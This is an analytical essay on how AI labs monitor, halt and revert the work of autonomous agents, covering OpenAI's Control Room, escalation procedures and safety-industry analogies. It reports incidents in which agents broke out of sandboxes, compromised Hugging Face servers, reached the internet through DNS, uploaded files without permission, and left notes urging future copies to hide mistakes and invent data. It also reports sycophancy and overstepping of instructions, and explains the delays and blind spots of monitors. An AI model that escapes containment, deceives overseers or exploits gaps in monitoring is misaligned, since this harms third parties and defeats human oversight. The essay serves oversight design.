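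OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools on models at least as capable as Sol, a predecessor of Astra. From 7 August, it also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any other purpose. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools. In August, the company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work.

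Under this rule, the agent may continue after half an hour only if the teams know that the alert was false, so it must pause if they are still unsure. If the teams instead had to prove danger before pausing the agent, they would leave it running when unsure. The teams are likely to be unsure after only 30 minutes, especially if the agent has left a long record, so this choice of default will probably decide many cases.

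"Conclusively" also sets a high standard. In the earlier example, an engineer who was 98% sure that an experiment was harmless should still have halted it. OpenAI's rule seems to require a halt there too, since 98% certainty is not conclusive.

However, the agent keeps running for the first half-hour while the teams investigate, and it may be better to pause it first. With the same illustrative figures of $200,000 for a day's halt and $20 million for the harm, a half-hour pause costs about $4,200. Suppose that one dangerous run in 20 would cause its harm during that half-hour. Pausing immediately then saves an expected $1 million per real alert, so it is worthwhile if more than about one alert in 240 is real. This estimate leaves out the cost of stopping and restarting a large training run, which may exceed the cost of the idle time. But if fewer than one in 240 of a company's highest-priority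 alerts were real, the company would have good reason to fix its monitor.

#### What "expected to" leaves open

Fortune reported that the new procedures call for the teams to pause a run immediately after the 30 minutes. OpenAI's own wording is weaker and leaves unclear whether one team's certainty is enough to clear an alert when another team still has doubts.

If the teams performed like the three illustrative reviewers in the previous section, 2.7% of dangerous runs would continue when all three teams had to clear an alert, compared with 65.7% when any one of them could.

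The Preparedness Framework is little help during the half-hour, because OpenAI designed its procedure for slower decisions. The company could remove the doubt by stating in the rule that any one of the three teams may pause the work and that all three must agree before clearing an alert.

### Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that stops a research job by denying it further output from a model. An agent needs that output to choose each new action. As Raj and CIOL describe it, the system works as follows:

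1. A researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation or a reinforcement learning experiment. The job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. If a model will act as an agent, the job also needs a link to an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. If it does, the model produces the output.
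4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier, and Control Room records the job as terminated.
5. The engine then denies the job's later requests.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds. The system handles so many requests that it stores recent permissions and briefly reuses them, so a job may keep receiving output for a short time after the order to stop. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay to zero.

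OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because research code is spread among many teams and changes often, while the engines are fewer and more uniform programs to protect. With the control there, a halt also does not depend on a job's own code responding to a shutdown command, which is useful when agents have written much of that code.

CIOL points out that, under this design, the research process may keep running after it loses permission, although it cannot get more output. For instance, an agent that had started a program to copy files could not give it new instructions, but the program might finish copying. Somebody therefore also needs the authority to shut down the computers that run the agents' programs.

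The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that Control Room is fail-closed, meaning that if a fault or an attacker disables it, the engines block all requests until the service returns. At the time of the report, this already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also keeps checking for models running outside the system, which Control Room could not stop.

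The disadvantage is that one faulty service could halt all of this research at once. Staff would then want a way to bypass it, and whoever could grant a bypass could override every halt. A company should require at least two people, one of them from the security team, to approve each bypass.

#### Who or what may order the stop

Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) reports that both researchers and monitoring systems can make Control Room stop a job, and The Insider adds that the model monitoring a training run can do this itself. Under the August rule, the monitor only alerted people, who made the decision.

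It is less clear whether a researcher may stop any job or only her own. The right to stop any job would be more useful. In the memory example, a colleague on another team might be the first to notice that the agent had shut down a logging program she depended on. If she could stop only her own jobs, she would have to find the agent's owner while the agent kept running.

A stop applies to a particular job identifier, so a researcher could presumably rerun the experiment under a new one unless OpenAI had also withdrawn approval of the safety case. Withdrawing that approval could quickly halt every job that depends on the same mistaken assumption.

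### An hour from concern to stop

The published limits allow 30 minutes to issue an alert, 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to enforce the decision. Assuming the August rule still applies, agents could keep working for just over an hour after a concern surfaces. In that time, 1,200 agents would do about 1,200 agent-hours of work, and a run as large as OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem would do about 10,000.

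Enforcement accounts for only about 12 of the 1,200 agent-hours, so eliminating its 35 seconds would make little difference. Letting the monitor stop the job as soon as it issues the alert would save about 600 agent-hours. The hour excludes the time before the concern surfaces, which has no limit because a monitor may never notice some problems.

Within an hour, an agent can do something that a halt will not undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a model was supposed to post its results only to Slack. After about an hour, it found a way out of its sandbox and submitted them to a public coding contest. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it. If a monitor had detected the first attempt and staff had taken all the time the August rule allows, they would have halted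 the model at about the moment the results became public.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained credentials for its platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

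OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors for these evaluations, so they could not alert anyone to consider halting the agents. Before the incident, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered riskiest. The engineer on duty could therefore have had full authority to stop the evaluation but seen no reason to do so.

OpenAI halted agents when it found that they had compromised its research infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that on 20 July the company shut down the container service it used for training. (Containers are packages that keep programs separate from one another.) In its research clusters, OpenAI also paused frontier models on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. By then, stopping the agents responsible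 meant also stopping a great deal of harmless research.

Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents' breach of Hugging Face. If the teams had then taken their full 30 minutes to decide and Control Room had taken 35 seconds to act, the agents would have stopped more than 29 hours before the breach.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself and, according to Diario TI, has published no independent validation. The company also expanded its monitoring after studying the same incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of escape would be. The replay tested only the alert, because a recording cannot show whether the people alerted would have stopped the agents.

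### The September DNS incident

OpenAI's monitors were running when the next escape happened on 20 September. An agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agent off the live internet. Teknófilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* gives the times from OpenAI's record. The deadline in the fourth row follows from the August rule.

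| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first reply from outside |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system issues a highest-priority alert |
| 10:05 | A person confirms that they are reviewing the alert |
| 10:32 | The teams' 30 minutes to decide run out |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run manually |

The monitoring worked well, since the alert came in less than half the time OpenAI allows. But the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, and two hours after the August deadline.

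The direct harm seems to have been slight, since the agent was only trying to identify the writer of a blog post. A delay of two and a half hours would not have been disastrous in the Hugging Face case either, because the replayed alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. But an agent that could do serious damage in an hour would have finished before anyone stopped it.

An automatic stop can make people slower to act. A reviewer who expects the system to halt a dangerous job may assume that it has done so, or that somebody has decided to let the job continue. The alert should therefore show whether the job is still running, and one named responder should be responsible for confirming that it has stopped.

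The link between the alert and the halt failed open, because the agent kept working when the automatic stop failed. Control Room would let OpenAI reverse this by having the system terminate any job whose highest-priority alert nobody had cleared after 30 minutes. The teams would then have to act to keep the work going, and a disagreement or a missed page would end in a halt.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the slow response led OpenAI to revise its procedures for intervening. OpenAI also found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitors had not always given these cases the expected severity rating. The monitors sometimes treated an agent as not having reached an outside service because it had obtained no useful information. Under the 30-minute rule, only the most serious alerts start the teams'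 clock, so a monitor that rates an alert too low may prevent a halt without anyone deciding against it.

OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption failed, and runs other than the affected one were also at risk, so the company paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

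### Who may overrule a monitor

The DNS incident is a good argument for letting monitors halt work without waiting for a person. An effective automatic stop at 10:02 would have ended the run two and a half hours earlier. Monitors sometimes raise false alarms, which is the usual objection to automatic halts, but a false halt does little harm if someone can promptly examine it and allow the work to continue. The company then has to decide who reviews these halts.

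After a model designed to work alone for hours or days took unwanted actions, OpenAI paused employees' access to it. In the summer of 2026, the company restored limited access with a new monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can review it and resume the work if she finds that the alarm was false.

The person deciding knows the task well but also wants it finished, as with Auto-Review, OpenAI's check on its coding agent. The override does make it practical to set the monitor to pause sessions on fairly weak evidence. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since adjusted the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

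But if most of the pauses a user sees are unnecessary, she may start letting the agent continue without looking carefully. She may also have little to lose by doing so. When OpenAI tested the monitor on recreated sessions, one of the actions it missed was an agent's failed attempt, without good reason, to enter other employees' computing environments, which OpenAI judged to be of low severity. Under OpenAI's rule, if the monitor had paused the session, the user could have let the agent continue, and those employees would have had no say.

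It would be better to let the user override the monitor only when her own files and computing time are at stake. If an agent may affect someone else's system, the owner of that system or the security team should decide. OpenAI's August rule already does something like this for the most serious alerts by sending them to three teams. In another post about Astra, OpenAI describes monitors that trigger a security response to review and interrupt high-risk activity, which also takes the decision away from the user.

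After a user overrides a halt, the monitor should keep running and be able to pause the session again on new evidence, because the user has explained only the strange action that triggered the halt. Whoever adjusts the monitor's sensitivity has more power than any single user, because one change can prevent thousands of future halts. A company should treat setting the sensitivity as a separate decision right and not give it to people whose projects the monitor interrupts.

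### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic relies heavily on blocking individual actions. The online monitor described earlier blocked more than 21,000 actions in August 2026, or about one every two minutes. If a person spent half an hour reviewing each block, Anthropic would need about 14 reviewers working around the clock. Most of the blocking therefore has to be automatic.

Blocking an action beforehand is better than halting the agent an hour later, provided the monitor recognises the danger. After a block, though, the agent is still running and may try something else. OpenAI found that its long-running model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. A monitor that judges actions one at a time may miss this. Anthropic's second system examines the record afterwards, when the agent may already have finished. One remedy would be to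 pause the session after several blocks and require a person to review it.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It also mentions recent cyber incidents at every major AI lab, so prevention alone seems unlikely to be enough. If the guardrails fail, an Anthropic employee who notices needs to know whether she may stop the agent herself, and the company's policies described above do not settle that.

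## Reverting work that agents have already done

Halting an agent does not undo the work it has already done. With a central control like the one in OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026), halting a job that has run for a month should take no longer than halting one that has run for an hour. Undoing the month's work is far harder, because people and other agents have built on it.

It is also harder to know when a revert is complete. Somebody has to decide how far to follow the consequences, as in the memory example. Claude writes most of the merged code at Anthropic, so many of those consequences will be in code that no person wrote.

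### What a company can undo

| Agent's output | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unmerged code | Delete it | Almost nothing, unless the agent has run it |
| Merged code | Restore the previous version | Anything built on it or produced with it |
| Datasets | Return to an earlier copy, or rebuild from the raw data | Models trained on the faulty version |
| Trained model weights | Return to an earlier checkpoint or model, or train again | The model's past output, including text that went into training other models |
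| Research conclusions | Withdraw them and tell everyone who relied on them | Decisions that people made because of them |
| Actions outside the company | Usually impossible; warn those affected and limit the damage | Copied files and other people's losses |

Carelessness can move an output down this table. A company can rebuild a dataset only if it still has the raw data, so it should store that data where agents cannot change it.

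Model weights are hard to revert because training spreads the effect of one bad file across billions of numbers, so engineers cannot simply find and delete what the model learned from it. They can sometimes undo part of the training, however. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hopes to put the same base model through new reinforcement learning. This would discard the last stage of training and keep the earlier, more general stage. It will help only if the fault arose in the last stage.

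Conclusions are the hardest output to trace, since no software records who believed a result. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026 with six reports of worrying behaviour. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, one report described copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in training that told their future selves in notes to hide mistakes and invent missing data. The pattern appeared in roughly 2% of the model's internal summaries. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases do not measure how common misalignment is. But even one result invented by an agent in a real experiment may lead a researcher to drop a promising project permanently.

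In another of the six cases, an unreleased model uploaded files to the public internet without permission while trying to satisfy a request for citations. A company can take such files down, but it cannot recall copies that strangers have made, so the most useful thing it can do is warn the people affected. Under its new framework, OpenAI publishes straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a closer look within 12. Complicated ones, particularly those involving third parties, take longer. The extra time is reasonable for a public report, which might reveal an unfixed weakness, but the company should privately warn the third party at once.

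### From freeze to record

Once someone finds a fault in an agent's finished work, the company should freeze whatever depends on it, as nuclear plants do with defective parts. New jobs should not start from the faulty code or data, jobs already using it should pause at the next checkpoint, and nobody should merge changes that build on it. A freeze is a kind of halt and is easy to lift, so the engineer on call should be able to impose one alone.

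The next step is to trace what used the faulty output, which depends on records the company made before anything went wrong. Every training job should record which versions of the code and data it used, and every research write-up should link to the runs behind it. The agent's own notes are not enough, because some agents have written notes to conceal mistakes. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof form, for example in storage where each record can be written only once. The person responsible for the faulty work usually knows best where to look, but she may prefer to find few consequences, so someone from another team should check her list.

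The company then has three options for each item on the list. It can repair the item, keeping it and correcting the fault. It can revert to the last clean version and discard or redo any later work. Or it can retrain the affected model from scratch with corrected code or data.

Any of these options may leave some risk, and repair usually leaves the most. Whoever accepts that risk should sign a short record of what may still be wrong, what evidence suggests the risk is tolerable, and what new finding would reopen the decision. Without a signature, a flawed model can stay in use simply because nobody got round to removing it. Researchers can also check the record before they train another model on this one's output.

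### Who may order a revert

In software operations, the engineer on call may usually roll back a release without approval. If a new version of a website starts failing at three in the morning, she restores the previous version and explains afterwards. This works because the previous version is still available and was working, the switch takes minutes, and the company can release the new version again if she was wrong.

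Merged code from an agent often meets the same conditions. Under the allocation proposed earlier, the person responsible for the code has the right to revert a routine change, but she may be asleep when the fault appears. The engineer on call should therefore have the right too, with a duty to tell her. But the security team should decide whether to revert code that affects security or permissions, because reverting it could bring back a vulnerability that somebody had fixed.

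The conditions are not met when the old version no longer exists or when reverting would destroy weeks of training. In those cases, the engineer should still be able to freeze the work, but someone with more knowledge and authority should decide what to do with it.

Under the earlier allocation, either the head of safety or the chief executive could revert a change to the next model. Keeping a model with a known fault should require the approval of both, because a mistaken reversal mostly wastes money, while a mistaken decision to keep a flawed model can harm people outside the company.

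### A faulty data filter

Suppose an agent writes a filter that removes instructions for breaking into computer systems from training data. The filter is merged on day 0. On day 9, an engineer notices that it skips every document above a certain length, so those documents have been entering the data unchecked. By then, three training runs have used the filtered data. The figures that follow are illustrative.

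- Run 1 was a small rehearsal that cost $10,000. Nobody has used the result.
- Run 2 cost $300,000 and tested whether removing this material makes a model worse at programming. It found no loss, but the filter had removed much less than anyone supposed. Two teams have already changed their plans because of the finding.
- Run 3 is the training of the next model, at $500,000 a day. It started 20 days before the merge and has used the filter since day 0.

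The engineer on call freezes the filter and all three runs. Correcting the filter takes the same work whatever happens next, so the table leaves that work out.

| | Repair | Reversal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | $15,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Run 2 | $450,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Run 3 | $4.6 million | $4.5 million | $14.5 million |
| All three | $5.07 million | $5.00 million | $14.81 million |

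Reversing Run 1 means throwing the model away, which loses only a result worth about $4,000. Reversing Run 2 means withdrawing its finding, and the two teams lose $500,000 of work. Repairing the finding means adjusting the analysis for $50,000, with a 40% chance that it still misleads the teams and costs them $1 million. Repeating the experiment properly costs less than withdrawing or repairing the finding.

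For Run 3, the company can restore the checkpoint from day 0 and repeat nine days of training, which costs $4.5 million. Starting again from the beginning would cost $14.5 million and gain nothing, because the first 20 days used clean data. If the run had started after the merge, it would have no clean checkpoint, and the company would have to start again to reverse it. Repairing the model instead would cost $600,000 for extra training and tests to suppress what it learned, with a 2% chance that this fails and the released model contributes to $200 million of damage.

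Choosing the cheapest option for each run costs about $4.8 million, or $200,000 less than reversing all three. Always retraining would cost three times as much.

The choice for Run 3 depends heavily on the estimated 2% chance of failure. Repair is cheaper if that chance is below 1.95%, since (4.5 − 0.6) / 200 = 0.0195. A research lead who puts it at 1% will expect repair to cost $2.6 million, while a safety officer who puts it at 3% will expect $6.6 million. Nobody can measure the chance that precisely, so whoever supplies the estimate in effect makes the decision. The figures also leave out the cost of finishing nine days late.

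Each further day of training adds $500,000 to the cost of reversal. If the engineer had found the fault on day 10, and the extra day had not increased the risk, repair would have been cheaper than reversal. The longer a company takes to detect a fault, the more financial reason it has not to revert the work.

#### When the decision should move up

Asking someone more senior takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the choice matters enough. Suppose the engineer on call would choose wrongly in 20% of cases, a research lead in 10%, and the head of safety and chief executive together in 5%. Suppose also that a wrong choice wastes, on average, half the difference in cost between the cheapest and most expensive options.

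Moving the decision from the engineer to the lead then saves 10% × 50% = 5% of the gap. If consulting the lead costs $1,000, it is worthwhile once the gap exceeds $20,000. Moving the decision from the lead to the two senior officials saves another 2.5% of the gap. If they need two hours, keeping Run 3 idle costs about $42,000, and their own time brings the total to around $50,000. Consulting them is therefore worthwhile once the gap exceeds $2 million.

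The gap is $11,000 for Run 1, $200,000 for Run 2 and $10 million for Run 3. The engineer can therefore discard Run 1 herself, but a research lead should decide about Run 2 and the company's top leadership about Run 3. The lead who decides about Run 2 should not be the person whose finding is in doubt. A fault that could harm outsiders should also go to someone more senior, even if it is cheap to fix, because the people deciding may not bear the loss.

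### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how repair and reversal can work together. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

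Before the launch, automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting the tests and user trials overrule the experts. However, the experts had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style, so a veto would have had to rest on a vague suspicion. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such evidence even when the measurements look good.

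The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI could fully reverse the model update because it still had the old model, but it could not undo the conversations people had already had with the new one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice may have reached many of them. OpenAI did not identify who approved the launch over the testers' doubts or who ordered the rollback.

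### Accidental grading of reasoning

A year later, OpenAI discovered a fault in models it had already released, and this time it kept them. Its monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI's policy is to hide this reasoning from the grader, another model that scores the work during reinforcement learning. A model that loses points for worrying reasoning may learn to leave out the worrying parts while behaving just as badly.

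On 7 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had seen the models' reasoning. According to the AI Advantage Team's *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026), a summary for business readers, the affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, so that model had been public for about two months before the disclosure. OpenAI found the error by running a new automated detector over past training, the kind of tracing that a revert requires.

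OpenAI corrected the grading, expanded the detector and asked three outside organisations to review its analysis. It did not tell customers to stop using the models. In terms of the procedure above, it repaired the training process and accepted the remaining risk in the models.

The fullest outside assessment of the evidence is *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI had found no easily measurable difference between scores from graders that were given the reasoning and scores from graders that were not. OpenAI's monitorability score, which estimates how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had released most of the datasets behind this score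 in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* two weeks before the disclosure, so outsiders could examine the method.

OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant for comparison and found the score unaffected. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, its main reasoning model, though that comparison would have been more informative. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied this kind of pressure and saw little change in the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

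Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion but pointed out that its tests could miss changes in rare kinds of reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1% of those attempts and lost points each time. That would be 15 in every million training attempts, too few to show up in the comparison of graders. The model could learn to stop mentioning the aim, and the monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of its reasoning had not changed. Whether so few attempts could have this effect depends partly on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons.

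The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such warning signs at perhaps 3%, and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. Even if the training had suppressed them, he expected the models' reasoning to reveal most attempts at damaging actions. The decision to keep the models therefore looks reasonable, but it rests partly on trust, because he says the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

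Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale when it exposed reasoning to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Two companies made this mistake independently and released several models before disclosing it, so automated checks during training are probably more useful than a better procedure for undoing the mistake afterwards.

The fault could also outlast the affected models. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of earlier ones, which could pass on a tendency to leave things out. Keeping the affected models' output out of later training would reduce this risk and cost much less than retraining them all. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did this, or who accepted the risk on its behalf.

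## Escalating a disagreement, and why people stay silent

Suppose a safety reviewer halts an experiment and the research lead wants it to continue. Under the allocation proposed earlier, the lead cannot restart her own agents, but she can ask someone more senior to overrule the halt. The company needs an escalation path for such requests and a rule for what the agents do while a request is pending. NASA has a detailed procedure for such disputes.

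### NASA's formal dissent

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that the board investigating the accident recommended an independent authority over technical engineering, and that NASA created its technical authorities in response. These officials oversee engineering, safety, and health on projects. NASA appoints and funds them separately from the projects, so a project manager cannot cut the budget of someone who objects to her plans.

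Technical authorities also hold a veto. NASA (2023) requires the relevant technical authority to agree, on the technical merits, before a project accepts a risk to safety or to the mission. The responsible manager must also formally accept the risk, and if people could be hurt, those at risk or their representatives must consent. An AI company could easily copy the first two requirements. The third is harder, because a company cannot consult every stranger whose server an agent might attack, though it can ask the owners of its own systems.

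NASA's technical authorities are not fully independent. Those for engineering and safety get their power through the associate administrator, who also supervises the officials running the projects. An AI company would have the same problem if its head of safety and its research leads all reported to the chief executive.

A NASA employee who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a Formal Dissent, which NASA called a Dissenting Opinion until 2020. The procedure has four main steps:

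1. The dissenter specifically asks for the formal process.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, followed by their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present this statement together to the next level of management.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal level by level, as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency. The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing at any level.

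A manager who rejects a dissent has to explain why, both to the dissenter and to the managers above.

The joint statement is the most useful part of this procedure for an AI company because it makes it harder for either side to give an executive a one-sided account. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* adds that it helps the next level decide efficiently. But the dissenter must have a clear rationale, not "vague or unyielding opposition", and NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* also expects her to be competent in the subject. The testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt slightly off might not have met these requirements. A company should therefore ask for written reasons when someone appeals, but not when she first halts the work.

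NASA's steps set no deadlines and do not specify whether the disputed work stops. A company supervising agents has to settle both, because an experiment that runs overnight may finish before the first hearing. It is also unclear how often such procedures change a decision. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of US government dissent channels by the watchdog group POGO, found few public success stories.

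### An escalation path with deadlines

The following path is for the experiment with network access described earlier. The time limits are illustrative.

| Who decides | Deadline after the halt | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and research lead, by agreement | 1 hour | The agents' logs and the lead's explanation |
| Security officer on duty, who did not set up the experiment | 5 hours | Joint statement |
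| Head of safety | 24 hours | Joint statement, and a check of the evidence by someone from another team |
| Chief executive and head of safety; both must agree to a restart | 3 days | The same, with the head of safety's written reasons |
| Board committee | 7 days | The full record, and a private talk with each side |

Even if the reviewer and the lead agree within the hour, the security officer has to confirm the restart, since the reviewer may have given way under pressure. The deadlines run through nights and weekends, so everyone on the list needs a deputy. If a deadline passes without a decision, the case moves up automatically and the agents stay stopped. Most disputes should end with the security officer or the head of safety. A dispute over the training of the next model could start with the head of safety, because enough money is at stake to justify her time.

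During the dispute, the engineer on call saves a checkpoint and makes sure nobody deletes logs or files. The lead's team can study the results it already has, and other experiments continue.

The joint statement should fit on a page. Besides the facts and positions that NASA requires, each side should estimate the probability of harm and the cost of a day's delay, and name a finding that would change its mind. Whoever makes the decision should sign a short explanation of it underneath. The board committee should receive these pages every quarter, because several overruled dissents about one team may reveal a problem that no single case shows.

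A stubborn reviewer could use this path to keep a project stopped for a week. To prevent that, the work should resume once the security officer or someone more senior decides in the lead's favour, even if the reviewer appeals. It should stay stopped only if a second reviewer reads the statement and signs it too. An appeal by the lead never restarts the work.

### Stopped or continuing by default

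Suppose a company has 100 such disputes a year, and in ten of them someone misses a deadline by a day. Suppose also that one disputed experiment in 20 is dangerous and would cause its harm during that day. With the earlier figures of $200,000 for a day's halt and $20 million for the harm, keeping the agents stopped wastes 9.5 × $200,000 = $1.9 million, while letting them continue costs 0.5 × $20 million = $10 million. Letting agents continue by default is cheaper only if fewer than about 1% of disputed experiments are dangerous. The true share is probably higher, since a reviewer has already found a reason to object.

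The default also affects who tries to get a decision. If work continues, the research lead benefits from every unanswered message, and the reviewer has to chase executives who may not know her. If work stops, the lead has to chase them. The lead usually has better access to executives, and a delay that costs $200,000 a day will get their attention.

Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, shows what can happen when the default in cases of doubt is to continue. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015), staff recommended replacing a corroding pipe during a maintenance shutdown in 2011. The planning team refused because no data showed that the pipe would fail within five years. Nobody appealed to the refinery's management. In March 2012 a company specialist found that the refinery was still not following the advice of Chevron's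 experts on inspecting such pipes. He reported this to the inspectors, but they could not order the work, and the pipe ruptured that August.

Stopping an agent is the wrong default when the interruption itself is dangerous. Halting an agent that is repairing a security flaw, for example, may leave the flaw open. Before such a task starts, the research lead and the reviewer should agree on a safe point to pause. For a routine code change, the lead can simply decide, as in the earlier allocation.

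### A dispute hour by hour

Suppose 200 agents are looking for faster ways to load training data and can reach a few outside websites that host software. The costs are the same as before.

- **Tuesday, 14:10.** A safety reviewer notices that the agents have written 6,000 files of unreadable text to storage they all share. She halts the experiment, and the engineer on call saves a checkpoint and locks the files.
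- **14:30.** The research lead objects. She thinks the files are compressed results that save the agents from repeating each other's work. The reviewer suspects that they contain advice on avoiding the monitor.
- **15:10.** The hour ends without agreement. In their joint statement, both accept that two thirds of the files decode as ordinary results. The lead puts the probability of serious harm at 0.5% and the reviewer puts it at 5%. Both write that decoding the remaining files could change their minds.
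- **19:10.** The security officer on duty has been busy with another alert and has not decided. The case passes to the head of safety, and the agents stay stopped.
- **Wednesday, 10:00.** The head of safety hears both sides together. An engineer from another team has now decoded all but 3% of the files and found only results.
- **10:30.** The head of safety allows a restart without the shared storage and writes down her reasons. The reviewer appeals because of the unread 3%. A second reviewer reads the statement but declines to sign it.
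- **11:00.** The agents resume work.
- **Thursday, 16:00.** The chief executive considers the appeal and lets the restart stand.

The halt lasted 20 hours and 50 minutes, cost about $174,000 and, as far as anyone knows, prevented no harm. If the work had continued by default from 19:10 on Tuesday, the company would have saved about $132,000 of that. But at that time, continuing was worth the risk only if the probability of harm was below about 0.7%. The lead believed it was below that level and the reviewer did not, and no one had yet read the evidence that would settle the question.

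The company should record this as a reasonable false halt. Its most damaging mistake was having nobody free to look at the files on Tuesday evening, which a second duty officer could have prevented.

### Authority that people do not use

All of this happens only if the reviewer halts the experiment at 14:10. Evidence from aviation and the oil industry suggests that many people in her position would say nothing, or voice a doubt and then let the work continue.

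#### Unstable approaches

An approach to a runway is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or descending too steeply below a set height. Airlines generally require crews to abandon such a landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Since 3.5% to 4% of all approaches are unstable, crews land when they should not on roughly one flight in 25 to 30.

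To find out why, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach. Some had recently had one that ended in a go-around and another that ended in a landing, and the researchers randomly chose which of the two each of these pilots would describe. This makes it unlikely that differences between the go-around and landing accounts were due only to differences between the pilots who gave them.

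Among these pilots, those who described a landing rated the risk they had perceived at 2.4 out of 6, compared with 4.2 for those who described a go-around. In the whole survey, 56% of pilots who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described a landing. Pilots also thought the official limits were unrealistic. Many believed they could safely correct the aircraft's speed as late as 500 feet above the ground, though many airlines' limits apply from 1,000 feet.

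Fear of the employer explains little of this. No more than 7% of pilots in any group said their company reprimanded people for go-arounds, and all groups strongly expected the company to support them if they made one. But only about half said their company reprimanded pilots for continuing an unstable approach. Pilots thus had little to fear from either choice, and continuing was easier.

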